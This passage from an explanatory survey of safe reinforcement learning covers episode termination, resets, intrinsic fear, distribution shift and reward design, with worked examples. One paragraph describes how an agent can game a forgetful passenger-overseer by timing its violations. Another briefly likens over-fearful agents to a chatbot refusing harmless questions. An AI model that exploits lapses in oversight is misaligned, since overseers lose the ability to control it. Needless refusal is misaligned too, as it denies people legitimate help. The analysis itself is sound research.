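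Survival probability is a poor substitute for a budget on average violation, though. Suppose the chance of surviving an episode is exp(−c), where c is the episode's total violation. One policy has a total violation of 10 in 1 percent of its episodes, another has 1,000 in 1 percent of its episodes, and neither has any violations in the rest. Each survives about 99 percent of its episodes, but their average violations per episode are 0.1 and 10. Enforcing a limit on fuel use or radiation exposure requires knowing the average, which can't be calculated from the survival probability.

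The paper tests this on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark whose limits apply to total cost. Its two algorithms greatly reduced violations overall while keeping competitive rewards. On the CarButton task, however, where the theory had predicted a mismatch, one of them either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward, depending on how severely it treated violations.

Graded termination worked better on simulated humanoids with up to 90 muscles, where there is no budget and a violation means that the gait is getting worse. The humanoid's reward was 1 minus its effort, so without limits it would have done best by not walking. The researchers therefore counted walking too slowly as a violation, along with excessive forces on the joints and the ground. The resulting gait matched human data about as well as the gait from an earlier specialised method (63 percent against 65),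 and training reached the best match after 21 million steps instead of 90 million. Harmful movements lowered the humanoid's return, but nothing strictly prevented it from making them after training.

### When an observer ends the episode

In all these methods, the limits are written into the program, which can measure each violation. A passenger who takes the wheel from a self-driving car gives the learner much less information. The ride ends, and the cause may be something the car did a minute earlier.

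Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this with an observer who keeps a hidden tally of costs. At each step, the observer ends the episode with probability

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(b − C))

where C is the sum of the costs so far and b sets the observer's patience. If b is 4 and each mistake costs 1, the chance of being stopped at any step is 1.8 percent with no mistakes, 12 percent after two, 50 percent after four and 98 percent after eight.

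Tennenholtz and colleagues have the agent estimate how much each action adds to the tally, whereas an ordinary learner would attribute the stop to the last action before it. The agent looks for the values that best explain when the observer stopped it and when the observer let it continue. The estimate for each action in a given state becomes more accurate the more often the agent tries that action there. Estimation is hardest when the tally is very low or very high, because one more mistake then barely changes the chance of a stop. In the example, the eighth mistake raises that chance only from 95 to 98 percent.

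The practical algorithm, TermPG, trains three networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, so that the agent doesn't avoid an action merely because its cost is uncertain. It adds the estimated tally to what the agent observes, and uses 1 − ρ as the discount factor. As the tally rises, future reward counts for less, as it does after a violation in CaT. But a CaT violation affects δ only at the step where it happens, whereas in TermPG each mistake makes later stops more likely.

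The researchers tested TermPG in a driving game in which the agent earns reward by overtaking other cars. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the car picking up coins. The agent could see the coins but received no penalty for collecting them. In the other version, five people watched recorded drives and stopped them when they felt "continual discomfort". A model trained on 512 of these stops then played the passenger. Average scores over five runs were as follows.

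| Learner | Coins | Human stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary learner, fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG without the changing discount factor | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| TermPG with a penalty for estimated costs | 6.0 | 11.8 |

Estimating the costs helped most in the coin game, where a penalty at the moment of the stop gave little information about which coins had caused the stop. With the human stops, TermPG's lead over the simple penalty is smaller than the variation between runs. Adding a penalty for the estimated costs gave the best score in one game but nearly eliminated TermPG's advantage in the other, so a designer would have to test the combination on each task.

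The passenger observing the agent in the driving game forgets mistakes after 30 of the agent's decisions, so an agent that maximises its return has no reason to avoid every coin. If a coin lies on the best line for overtaking, the agent can take it, drive carefully until the passenger has forgotten, and then take another.

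## Curious game players and self-resetting robots: what a return to the start teaches

Ending an episode removes all of an agent's future reward, whereas a reset reduces it only by as much as the start is worse than the place the agent left. In Cliff Walking, the 100-point penalty is much larger than this reduction. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect of resets on their own, because its agents played video games with no points for playing well and no penalty for dying.

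### A reward for failing to predict

The agents earned reward only for reaching something they could not predict. One neural network condenses each screen image into a list of numbers, its features. A second network, the forward model, predicts the next screen's features from the current screen and the agent's action. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the features of the screen that appears:

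r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current screen, a the action, x′ the next screen, φ the features and f the prediction. If the forward model predicts (2, 1) and the features are actually (2, 4), the reward is 9. The model keeps training on what the agent sees, so next time it may predict (2, 3), and the reward for the same event would be 1. The agent gets almost no reward for scenes it has seen many times.

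Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that tells the learner an episode has ended. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that gets 1 point for every step it is alive can score well because staying alive requires hitting the ball. The curiosity reward is a square, so it is never negative, and with ordinary terminations it would also have favoured long games. The agent could then have scored well because of the termination signal alone, just as the imitation learner learned to stay upright on Hopper without any demonstrations.

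Without the end-of-episode signal, the learner treats death as an ordinary step to the first screen of a new game, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two 3D mazes, and two physics simulations. The best agents used features from a network trained to work out the agent's action from two successive screens. They scored more game points than a random player in 75 percent of the Atari games according to the main text, and in about 71 percent according to the appendix. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

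The agents also learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death returned them to the beginning of the game, which they could already predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

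This explanation fits the behaviour, but the study did not test it by changing what follows a death, such as by starting each new game on an unfamiliar level. Beating a random player is also a low standard, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than a random player.

### When dying pays

If a dull start deters the agent from dying, a more interesting one should deter it less. Suppose a game opens with ten steps of familiar scenes that earn 0.1 each, and the new territory beyond them earns 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 10 from the new territory and about 4.1 from the start, of which 0.65 comes from the opening scenes and 3.5 from what follows. Dying takes one step, earns nothing and returns the agent to the start, so it is worth 0.9 × 4.1, or 3.7.

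| Situation | Playing on | Dying |
|---|---|---|
| In new territory | 10 | 3.7 |
| In a dead end, 20 dull steps from new territory | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| In new territory, but every game starts on an unfamiliar level that earns 2 per step | 10 | 18 |

In the dead end, dying lets the agent reach new territory after 11 steps instead of 20. In the last case, the start is the more interesting place. Burda and colleagues do not report any agent that sought death, so these two cases are predictions from the arithmetic.

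Curiosity rewards also shrink as the forward model improves. Once the agent earns only 0.1 per step in the new territory, every state is worth 1 and dying is worth 0.9. The reset then barely deters the agent, although the game is as dangerous as before.

Burda and colleagues put a television in one of their mazes and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The television never became predictable, and it drastically slowed the agents' progress towards the goal. If the television stood in the starting room, a reset would take the agent straight back to it. The researchers restored the end-of-episode signal in their experiments that combined curiosity with the game's score.

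### Leave No Trace: a second policy that undoes the first

A game restarts automatically, but when a robot pushes a puck off a table, training stops until somebody fetches it. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains the agent to do most of the resetting itself.

The agent has two policies that take turns. The forward policy earns the ordinary task reward. The reset policy earns reward for bringing the agent or the object back to where it started; for a running robot, that means standing upright near the starting point. Before the forward policy's next action goes ahead, the program checks the reset policy's value estimate for it:

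abort if Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

In an early abort, the program discards the action and hands control to the reset policy. If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, and the learner does not discount future rewards, Q_reset is the probability of returning to the start. A threshold of 0.4 then blocks any action that seems to leave less than a 40 percent chance of returning. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the program requests a manual reset.

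The agent receives no special penalty at a hazard, and the episode does not end there. A robot that runs off a cliff stays at the bottom, where the reset policy earns little reward, so the agent learns lower reset values for the actions that led there. The designer does not have to list the hazards. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that such lists become awkward because rules need exceptions, as when a robot should avoid hitting itself except while clapping.

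The designer still has to choose the reset reward and the threshold, and with discounting the threshold can't separate a risky return from a long one. The simulated robots had rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a usual threshold of 10. Suppose the reset reward is 1 at the start and 0 elsewhere. An action is then worth 10 if the robot is certain to get back to the start in 229 steps, or if it has a 10 percent chance of being there immediately.

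Estimates for unfamiliar states can be badly wrong, so Eysenbach and colleagues train an ensemble, usually of 20 value networks that start from different random settings. Suppose three of them estimate 5, 12 and 19 for an action, and the threshold is 10. A pessimistic rule aborts because one estimate is below 10. A rule based on the average, which is 12, allows the action, as does an optimistic rule, which aborts only if every estimate is below 10.

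On a small gridworld, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently. With high thresholds, the other two rules kept the agent from ever solving the task. This is a kind of inaction trap, because an agent that may not enter unfamiliar squares cannot find out that it could have returned from them. On the simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference, but with a single network instead of an ensemble, the agent failed to learn the puck-pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

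On the gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without lengthening training. On the puck task, the agent learned more slowly than one that got a manual reset after every episode, but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as the ordinary agent and ended with a substantially higher reward, perhaps because the ordinary agent had wasted much of its training at the bottom of the cliff. Allowing four attempts at a reset instead of one cut manual resets on the puck task by a further factor of 2.5 and lowered the reward by less than a quarter.

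All of these experiments ran in simulation, where the program could read the exact state to check whether a reset had worked. The figures are medians over only the training runs that solved the task, which can make a method that sometimes fails look better than it is, although in most experiments all five runs succeeded.

Eysenbach and colleagues concede that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The number of accidents needed depends on which states the networks treat as similar. The method also counts every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

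### Safety as being able to get home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) had already defined safety as the ability to return. Standard exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, but a crashed helicopter cannot return to flight. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random moment, a return policy can bring it home with probability at least δ. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The algorithm may therefore explore less than it safely could.

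Their definition applies to whole policies because safety depends on how often the agent takes a risk. Suppose an action has a 5 percent chance of breaking the robot and otherwise leaves an easy way home. A check on each action with a threshold of 0.9, as in Leave No Trace, would approve it every time. After taking the action 20 times, the robot has a 36 percent chance of being intact.

A state can be unsafe to visit even if a way back exists. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent is certain that one of two routes leads back from a state, but each is equally likely to be the right one. Going there is unsafe because the agent could pick the wrong route.

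They suggest a way for the agent to learn about some dangers without visiting them first. It can start with beliefs that link the outcomes of different actions, so that trying one action teaches it about others. A rover that slips on a gentle slope can then expect worse from a steep one. This requires someone to give the agent the correct links beforehand.

### What a recovery costs

If the agent recovers from accidents by itself, the learner needs a value for what happens afterwards. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) studied this on a one-tenth-scale racing car. After a collision, a fixed controller backs the car away from the wall, and then the learned policy resumes driving.

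They compared three ways to count the future after a collision. In simulation, a car far from any wall had a future worth about 26 points, and a recovery took 38 steps on average. The figures below use γ = 0.99 and assume the car's future is worth 26 points again once it has recovered. The last column shows how often test drives ended in a collision on each of three simulated tracks.

| Treatment of the collision | Future part of the target | Drives ending in a collision |
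|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0 | 70%, 87%, 73% |
| Recovery counted as instant | 0.99 × 26 = 25.7 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Recovery counted at its real length (ReBound) | 0.99³⁹ × 26 = 17.6 | 3%, 30%, 33% |

All the learners also received a penalty that grew with the car's speed at the collision. When recovery was counted as instant, the reset added no further disadvantage, and the penalty alone did not keep the car from hitting the walls.

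Termination discards 17.6 points, which Honda and colleagues call a hidden collision penalty because it appears nowhere in the reward. This penalty grows as recovery gets faster, even though a faster recovery makes a collision less harmful. The larger penalty did not make the car safer than ReBound did. The value network trained with terminations smoothed out the sudden drop in value just before a wall, where accuracy mattered most.

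The table overstates the benefit of counting recovery time, because ReBound also subtracts the average reward from every reward to stabilise training. Without that step, ReBound crashed in 50, 97 and 93 percent of drives, much closer to the instant-recovery learner's rates. On a real track, ReBound averaged 2.0 metres per second and the termination learner averaged 1.4, but each result comes from a single training run.

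When a robot has a human helper, the time lost includes the helper's time. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a robot arm with two policies that undo each other's work, one placing a cube in a tray and the other taking it out. They compared a rule that keeps trying with one that calls for help after two failures in a row, much like the limit N in Leave No Trace. Calling for help saved no robot time. Attempts to place the cube right after a failed attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as all placing attempts (28 of 47), so two failures did not show that the robot was stuck. The study was small, with five sessions and 51 minutes of robot time, and the difference between the two rules was not statistically significant.

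Language models now handle parts of robot practice. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routines, such as one that pulls a graphics card out of a motherboard so that the robot can practise inserting it again. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses vision-language models to run the whole practice loop.

### What the reset hides

A reset during training repairs damage that would last in real use. If somebody tidies the table after every task, a cube that falls on the floor spoils only that task. In a home, the cube stays on the floor, just as a remark in a live conversation can't be taken back.

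Removing resets also takes away help with learning that is unrelated to hazards. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) shows that learning can fail when a simulated robot no longer gets timed resets, even if it is still reset after a fall. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, found that resets at random moments sped up learning on a windy cliff board without changing the best policy. The agent's actions don't cause these random resets, so the resets don't teach it to avoid anything.

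Irreversible hazards are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance per step of getting permanently stuck. With a reset every 100 steps, it gets stuck in about 10 percent of episodes and starts afresh each time. Without resets, its chance of still being free is 37 percent after 1,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 5,000. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, use this argument to explain what happened to reset-free learners in their simulations.

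Their benchmark pairs each trap with a copy of the same shape from which the agent can escape. In one task, a force pulls the agent into the trap harder than the agent can push back. With the trap at full size, Leave No Trace and other reset-free methods ended nearly every test run inside it, but they ended no runs inside the escapable copy. Agents with regular resets stayed out almost entirely. The comparison puts Leave No Trace at a disadvantage, because the method was meant to call a person when stuck and the benchmark doesn't provide that help.

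Shaik and Venkataraman also tried a safety filter that, like the early abort, estimates the chance of getting back. It cut the share of trapped runs from 85 to 21 percent for a medium-sized trap, but only from 93 to 91 percent for the largest. A filter with perfect information from the simulator prevented the agent from ever getting trapped, but at the two largest trap sizes the agent also never reached its goal.

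In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two large pre-trained robot models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The simulated arm had 80 steps to put an object in its place before the next task began. Success rates after training fell steeply as scene resets became rarer.

| Scene reset | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| After every task | 65% | 65% |
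| After every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| After every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

Once objects drifted out of reach, the arm earned no more reward to learn from. Returning the arm to its usual pose between tasks raised SpatialVLA's last figure to about 14 percent. A script that also reset the scene whenever an object was out of reach raised it to 64 percent, but it used information only available in a simulator. A learned reset in the style of Leave No Trace did not help. Wu and colleagues explain that the reset was as hard to learn as the task itself, and the arm could still get stuck while practising it.

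Yet training with fewer resets produced policies that coped better with mess. Wu and colleagues compared models trained for equally long with a scene reset after every task or after every four, this time with the arm returning to its usual pose. They then gave each model four tasks in a row without tidying up in between. Both kinds of training gave similar results on the first task. On the second, SpatialVLA succeeded 33 percent of the time when trained with fewer resets, compared with 18 percent when trained with more. By the fourth, the version trained with fewer resets succeeded about three times as often as the other. A test that reset the scene before every task would have missed most of that difference.

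## Intrinsic fear and moved lava: forgetting hazards and fearing too much

In the robot-arm tests, models trained with frequent resets did badly when objects were out of place. An agent's knowledge of a hazard can likewise fail in conditions that differ from training. The agent can also learn to treat harmless places as dangerous, or forget the hazard as training continues. All three faults come from the way a neural network stores its value estimates.

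### How one penalty changes many estimates

A network turns each observation into a list of numbers, its features, and combines them into a value. Suppose a simple network's only two features are whether a square is red and whether it is in the top row. The value of a square is the sum of the weights of the features it has, and both weights start at 0. The agent steps onto red lava in the top row, and the learning target is −10. At a learning rate of 0.25, the update lowers both weights by 2.5. The agent then walks many times over plain floor in the top row, where nothing happens.

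| Square | Value after the lava | Value after many safe walks |
|---|---|---|
| Red lava, top row | −5 | −2.5 |
| Red lava, bottom row | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Plain floor, top row | −2.5 | 0 |
| Blue lava, bottom row | 0 | 0 |

The harmless plain floor loses value, which is over-generalisation. Red lava in the bottom row gets only half the warning, and blue lava gets none. The safe walks correct the mistake about the plain floor by raising the top-row weight back to 0, but this also removes half the warning about the lava the agent touched. If the room had a red carpet, walking on it would remove the other half. A real network learns its own features and has far more of them, so a designer can't easily tell which squares share a weight.

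### Forgetting the catastrophe

Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argued in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of fading makes some agents repeat their worst mistakes for as long as they train. They studied DQN, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network and trains it on random samples of past steps stored in a replay buffer.

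The agent first learns from a mixture of safe and fatal steps and begins to avoid the catastrophe. Its new policy then produces almost only safe steps. As these fill the training data, the network's estimates for the dangerous states drift until the agent tries them again. If an agent has 100 fatal steps among its first 10,000 and none in the next million, a buffer that holds only the latest 10,000 steps will contain no fatal ones. Even if the buffer holds every step, only about one in 316 training batches of 32 steps will contain a fatal one.

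A larger penalty doesn't prevent this forgetting, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the step that incurred it. An agent that stores its values in a table doesn't forget this way, since safe steps elsewhere don't change the entry for the fatal move.

Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the new height. A player who goes past either end falls, and the episode ends. Walking right from the middle earns about 38 points before the fall, while hovering near 0.9 earns 0.9 points per move indefinitely. Ending the episode therefore makes staying on the hill the best policy, even without a penalty for falling.

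The DQN quickly learned to turn back near the top. With further training, it switched repeatedly between this policy and one that always moved right, and its rate of falls settled at a constant level instead of shrinking. The same happened on Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. An on-policy version of DQN, based on Expected Sarsa, did not solve the problem.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Lipton and colleagues also trained the network more often on its past catastrophes, which should have helped if it only lacked examples, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN. They suggest that the learner needs information about a danger zone around the catastrophe, because by the last step before a fall it may be too late to turn back.

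### A separate record of danger

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within k steps of state s, where k is called the fear radius. After a catastrophe, the program copies the last k states into a danger list and the earlier states of that episode into a safe list. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of examples from both lists. Because catastrophes are rare, the program can keep the whole danger list, however long the agent goes without another catastrophe.

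The ordinary Q-learning target then loses an amount proportional to the fear:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the strength of the effect. At λ = 40, the setting for Adventure Seeker, a fear of 0.5 subtracts 20 points, more than the agent can earn in 20 moves. The designer has to provide only a way to detect a catastrophe after it has happened, such as an impact sensor in a car, and does not have to list the dangerous states.

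With a fear radius of 5, all the agents on Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, an ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while some agents with intrinsic fear had only a few hundred before surviving for millions of steps. Others kept failing because their fear rose only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore increased the radius to 20.

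*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016), an expanded version of the paper, tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, and counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often. In Freeway, a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road, and being hit by a car sends it back to the start. The ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the agent with intrinsic fear scored significantly more but died about as often. It seemed to die less often early in training and later to accept more deaths in exchange for points, so remembering a danger did not by itself make avoiding it the best policy.

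The paper also proves a limit on how much reward the agent gives up. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. The fear penalty then lowers that policy's average reward by at most λε per step. The best policy under the modified rewards scores at least as well with the penalty included, and removing the penalty can only raise its score. On the original task, it therefore earns at most λε less per step than the original best policy.

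At λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the agent gives up at most 0.005 points per step. At λ = 40 and the same ε, the limit is 0.4, and once ε reaches 0.025, the limit is high enough for the agent to lose all its reward. The theorem does not limit the number of catastrophes.

### A corridor beside the lava

The danger zone can cover states the agent should use. Early in Cart-Pole training, every episode lasts fewer than 20 steps, so a radius of 20 puts every state on the danger list. Lipton and colleagues dealt with this by raising the fear factor gradually from 0 over a million steps.

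Suppose the shortest route to a goal takes 11 moves through a ten-square corridor with lava along one side, and a detour away from the lava takes 17. Each move loses 1 point, rewards are undiscounted, and λ is 5. During training, the agent has a 2.5 percent chance of randomly moving into the lava each time it moves from a corridor square. If F equals the true probability of a fall within k steps, the routes compare as follows.

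| Fear radius k | Fear on the first square | Total fear in the corridor | Corridor score | Detour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.25 | −12.3 | −17 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.96 | −15.8 | −17 |
| 10 | 0.224 | 1.28 | −17.4 | −17 |

With a radius of 10, the agent takes the detour even though the corridor is no more dangerous than before. An ordinary penalty of 5 for falling would lower the corridor's score by about 1.1 points, because about 22 percent of crossings end in the lava. The fear penalty lowers it by 6.4 points, because it penalizes the agent on every square for the same possible accident.

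The training method makes the problem worse. Half of the fear model's training examples come from the danger list, however rare danger is, so its output is not a true probability. If danger states make up 1 percent of all recorded states, a perfectly trained model gives a square with a 2.5 percent risk a score of about 0.72. With that score, the agent would take the detour even with a radius of 1.

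A false alarm has the same effect. If the lava is really a red carpet, the corridor is harmless, but an average fear above 0.12 still makes the detour the better route. A chatbot that refuses harmless questions because they resemble harmful ones makes a similar mistake. The error can last because an agent that avoids the corridor adds few safe crossings to the safe list.

Lipton and colleagues prove a second theorem to show that their method tolerates errors in the fear model. If the learner uses its normal discount factor, the loss in average reward is at most proportional to

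λ [ d + log(1/δ) ] / N

where N is the number of labelled states, d measures how flexible the model is (its VC dimension), and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. More data therefore reduces the loss, but the proof uses a constant of 3,200. For λ = 0.5 and d = 1,000, it takes at least 1.6 million labelled states for the bound to fall below 1, the largest possible loss. The paper also suggests planning with a smaller discount factor. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.98 halves this part of the bound but adds a term equal to about half the maximum reward.

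The proof has a gap because it averages the model's errors only over the states that the finished agent visits. In the red carpet example, an agent with a false alarm takes the detour, where the model makes no errors, so the average is 0 even though the agent wastes six moves on every trip. Closing the gap would require the model to also be accurate along the route that the agent would take without the false alarm.

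### Lava that moves by one square

Fear of the squares next to a hazard can also protect an agent if the hazard moves. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small safety tests from DeepMind, includes a lava lake with a bridge across it. The agent trained on one layout and was tested with the bridge one square higher or lower, chosen at random. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, each step lost 1 point, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* explains that lava gave a negative reward and ended the episode, and that the shortest route in training ran right beside it.

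Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each: Rainbow, an improved DQN, and A2C, an on-policy learner. Their average test scores were −72.5 and −78.5. Some of the trained agents ran straight at the lava, while others pushed against the same wall for the whole episode, which scores −100. Because both falls and timeouts lowered the scores, the averages don't show how often an agent touched the lava. The researchers discarded the worst quarter of the 20 training runs per agent, so the full set may have done even worse.

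The agents received a numerical map of the whole board, so they could see the new layout. But the lava had always been in the same place during training. A rule such as "avoid lava" and a fixed list of safe moves would have earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor learning the rule. The hazard signal was correct, but the training data did not show whether the danger came from the lava itself or from its location.

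Leike and colleagues suggest that the agent could either look for the lava and steer around it, or follow the path that stays as far as possible from where the lava was in training. The second approach works even if the agent can't see the change. SARSA's detour in Cliff Walking would still be safe if the cliff shifted by one square, unlike Q-learning's path along the edge. The caution that wastes moves in the corridor would be useful here, but the agent can't tell from a single layout which situation it is in.

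### More layouts, and different kinds of mistake

Showing the agent many layouts makes the position of the lava a less reliable clue. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, used 5-by-5 boards with one lava square and one goal. The agent earned 1 point at the goal and lost 1 at the lava, and either ended the episode. After training on 1,000 boards, a DQN still sometimes walked into lava on new ones.

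Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these failures. So did a classifier that blocked any move it predicted would be catastrophic and then checked the agent's next-best move. But with more than 100 training boards, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new boards than the ordinary DQN. Kenton and colleagues suspect that false alarms stopped it from reaching some goals. They consider this trade-off worthwhile when a catastrophe is much worse than an unfinished task.

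The improvement mostly disappeared in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Averaging five agents did not significantly reduce falls into lava. On the small boards, the fatal move came one step before the lava, but in CoinRun a bad jump leads to a fall several steps later, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. When the five agents had trained on only ten levels, disagreement among their value estimates helped predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less when they had trained on more levels, or when predicting a fall ten steps ahead, which would have given a human more time to intervene.

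*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) questions whether a lesson about one hazard should transfer to another. Its test board also has lava, but entering lava on two neighbouring squares counts as two unrelated mistakes. One might stand for a dog running into the road and the other for a patch of ice. The board has about 2 × 10²⁵ possible lava arrangements, so no agent could experience them all. The aim is never to repeat a particular mistake, which is more modest than recognising every danger of the same kind.

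The moved-lava test is still in use. Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* provides one variant for training and another for testing. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on it with a program that generates boards with lava in random places. The boards are small enough for a computer to calculate the best route on each and compare it with the agent's choice.

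Other tests change the obstacles instead. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts new obstacles across the route that was best in training, and describes even the removal of a single obstacle as a major change for an agent that has seen only one layout. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alters one part of a task on a 30-by-30 board after 250 training episodes, then lets DQN, A2C and PPO continue learning. This kind of test can measure how quickly an agent recovers, whereas an agent in the 2017 test had to cope without further training.

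### Anticipated fear in driving

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, combine intrinsic fear with help from an expert. Their method, SAGE, uses several networks to predict what will happen over the next few steps. It calculates fear as

F = βc + (1 − β)σ

where c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and β sets the balance between them. If F exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over the controls. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The threshold falls when the networks have recently predicted badly, so the expert steps in sooner in unfamiliar conditions.

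This can give an unfamiliar road a higher fear value than a more dangerous one. Suppose β is 0.5 and the threshold ranges from 0.6 in familiar conditions to 0.2 in the most unfamiliar ones. At a familiar junction with c = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, the fear is 0.2 and the agent keeps control. On an unfamiliar empty road with c = 0.05 and σ = 0.65, the fear is 0.35. If the threshold there is 0.3, the expert takes over, although the predicted risk is only a sixth of the risk at the junction.

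Ideally, this extra fear fades as the agent gets to know the road. But something inherently random could keep the fear high, because SAGE calculates σ by averaging the spread that each network predicts, not by measuring how much the networks disagree. The television in the curiosity experiments likewise never became predictable.

SAGE also subtracts λF from the value of the next state in the learning target, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier adjusted to keep average fear within a chosen limit. An actual violation ends the episode with a penalty large enough to satisfy a bound like that of Thomas and colleagues. The agent learns to imitate the expert's actions during takeovers, giving more weight to those it estimates are better than its own.

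Hu and colleagues trained agents on one simulated route for 1,000 episodes, then moved them to another for 500. After the switch, a standard learner and an earlier fear-based learner, FNI-RL, succeeded less often and had more collisions and red-light violations. SAGE's performance dropped less and recovered faster. Its fear and number of takeovers rose immediately, then declined. But its expert on the new route was a policy already trained there, so SAGE had help that the other agents lacked. Training also ended on the second route, so this test doesn't show whether the agent still remembered the dangers of the first.

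In another experiment, Hu and colleagues used recorded traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company, with 400 scenarios for training and 100 for testing. They also created adversarial versions in which other vehicles behaved more dangerously, for example by cutting in sharply. The table shows the percentage of drives that ended in a collision.

| Learner | Normal, training | Normal, new | Adversarial, training | Adversarial, new |
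|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 18.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 43.8 |
| TD3 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| FNI-RL | 9.8 | 12.4 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| SAGE | 4.8 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 13.2 |

SAGE had the fewest collisions in every column, and not simply because it drove slowly. In the new adversarial scenarios, its average speed was only about 5 percent lower than that of SAC, a standard learner. But in normal traffic, its collision rate nearly doubled from the training scenarios to new ones, so much of its skill was specific to the training scenarios.

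These comparisons don't separate the effect of fear from that of expert help. Tests on a small ground robot come closer, because they include HG-DAgger, a method that also learns from expert interventions. On four courses with 20 attempts each, SAGE reached the goal in all 80 attempts, HG-DAgger in 70 and SAC in 47.

The robot tests also show caution becoming less disruptive with practice. When another vehicle cut across the robot's path, the expert usually stopped abruptly. After repeated rounds of driving and retraining, the agent learned to pass behind the vehicle without stopping. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that expert takeovers can make the agent too cautious early in training. They also warn that damaged sensors or very unusual scenes can distort the fear signal, so that the expert takes over too late or when there is no danger.

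## Simulated driving: pricing a collision against not moving

In the driving experiments with SAGE, an expert took control whenever the agent's fear rose too high. When a simulated car learns without an expert, the designer must decide how many points to deduct for a collision. If the penalty is too small, a reckless driver outscores a parked car, and if it is too large, the agent learns not to set off.

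Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, convert the points in a reward function into a distance that people can judge. It is the distance driven per collision at which driving and staying parked are worth the same.

### The indifference point

Suppose a trip can end in three ways. The car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or never leaves its parking space. Most people would rank success first, staying parked second and the crash last. If the reward function produces the same order, there is a probability of success, p, at which setting off and staying parked have equal expected returns:

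G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

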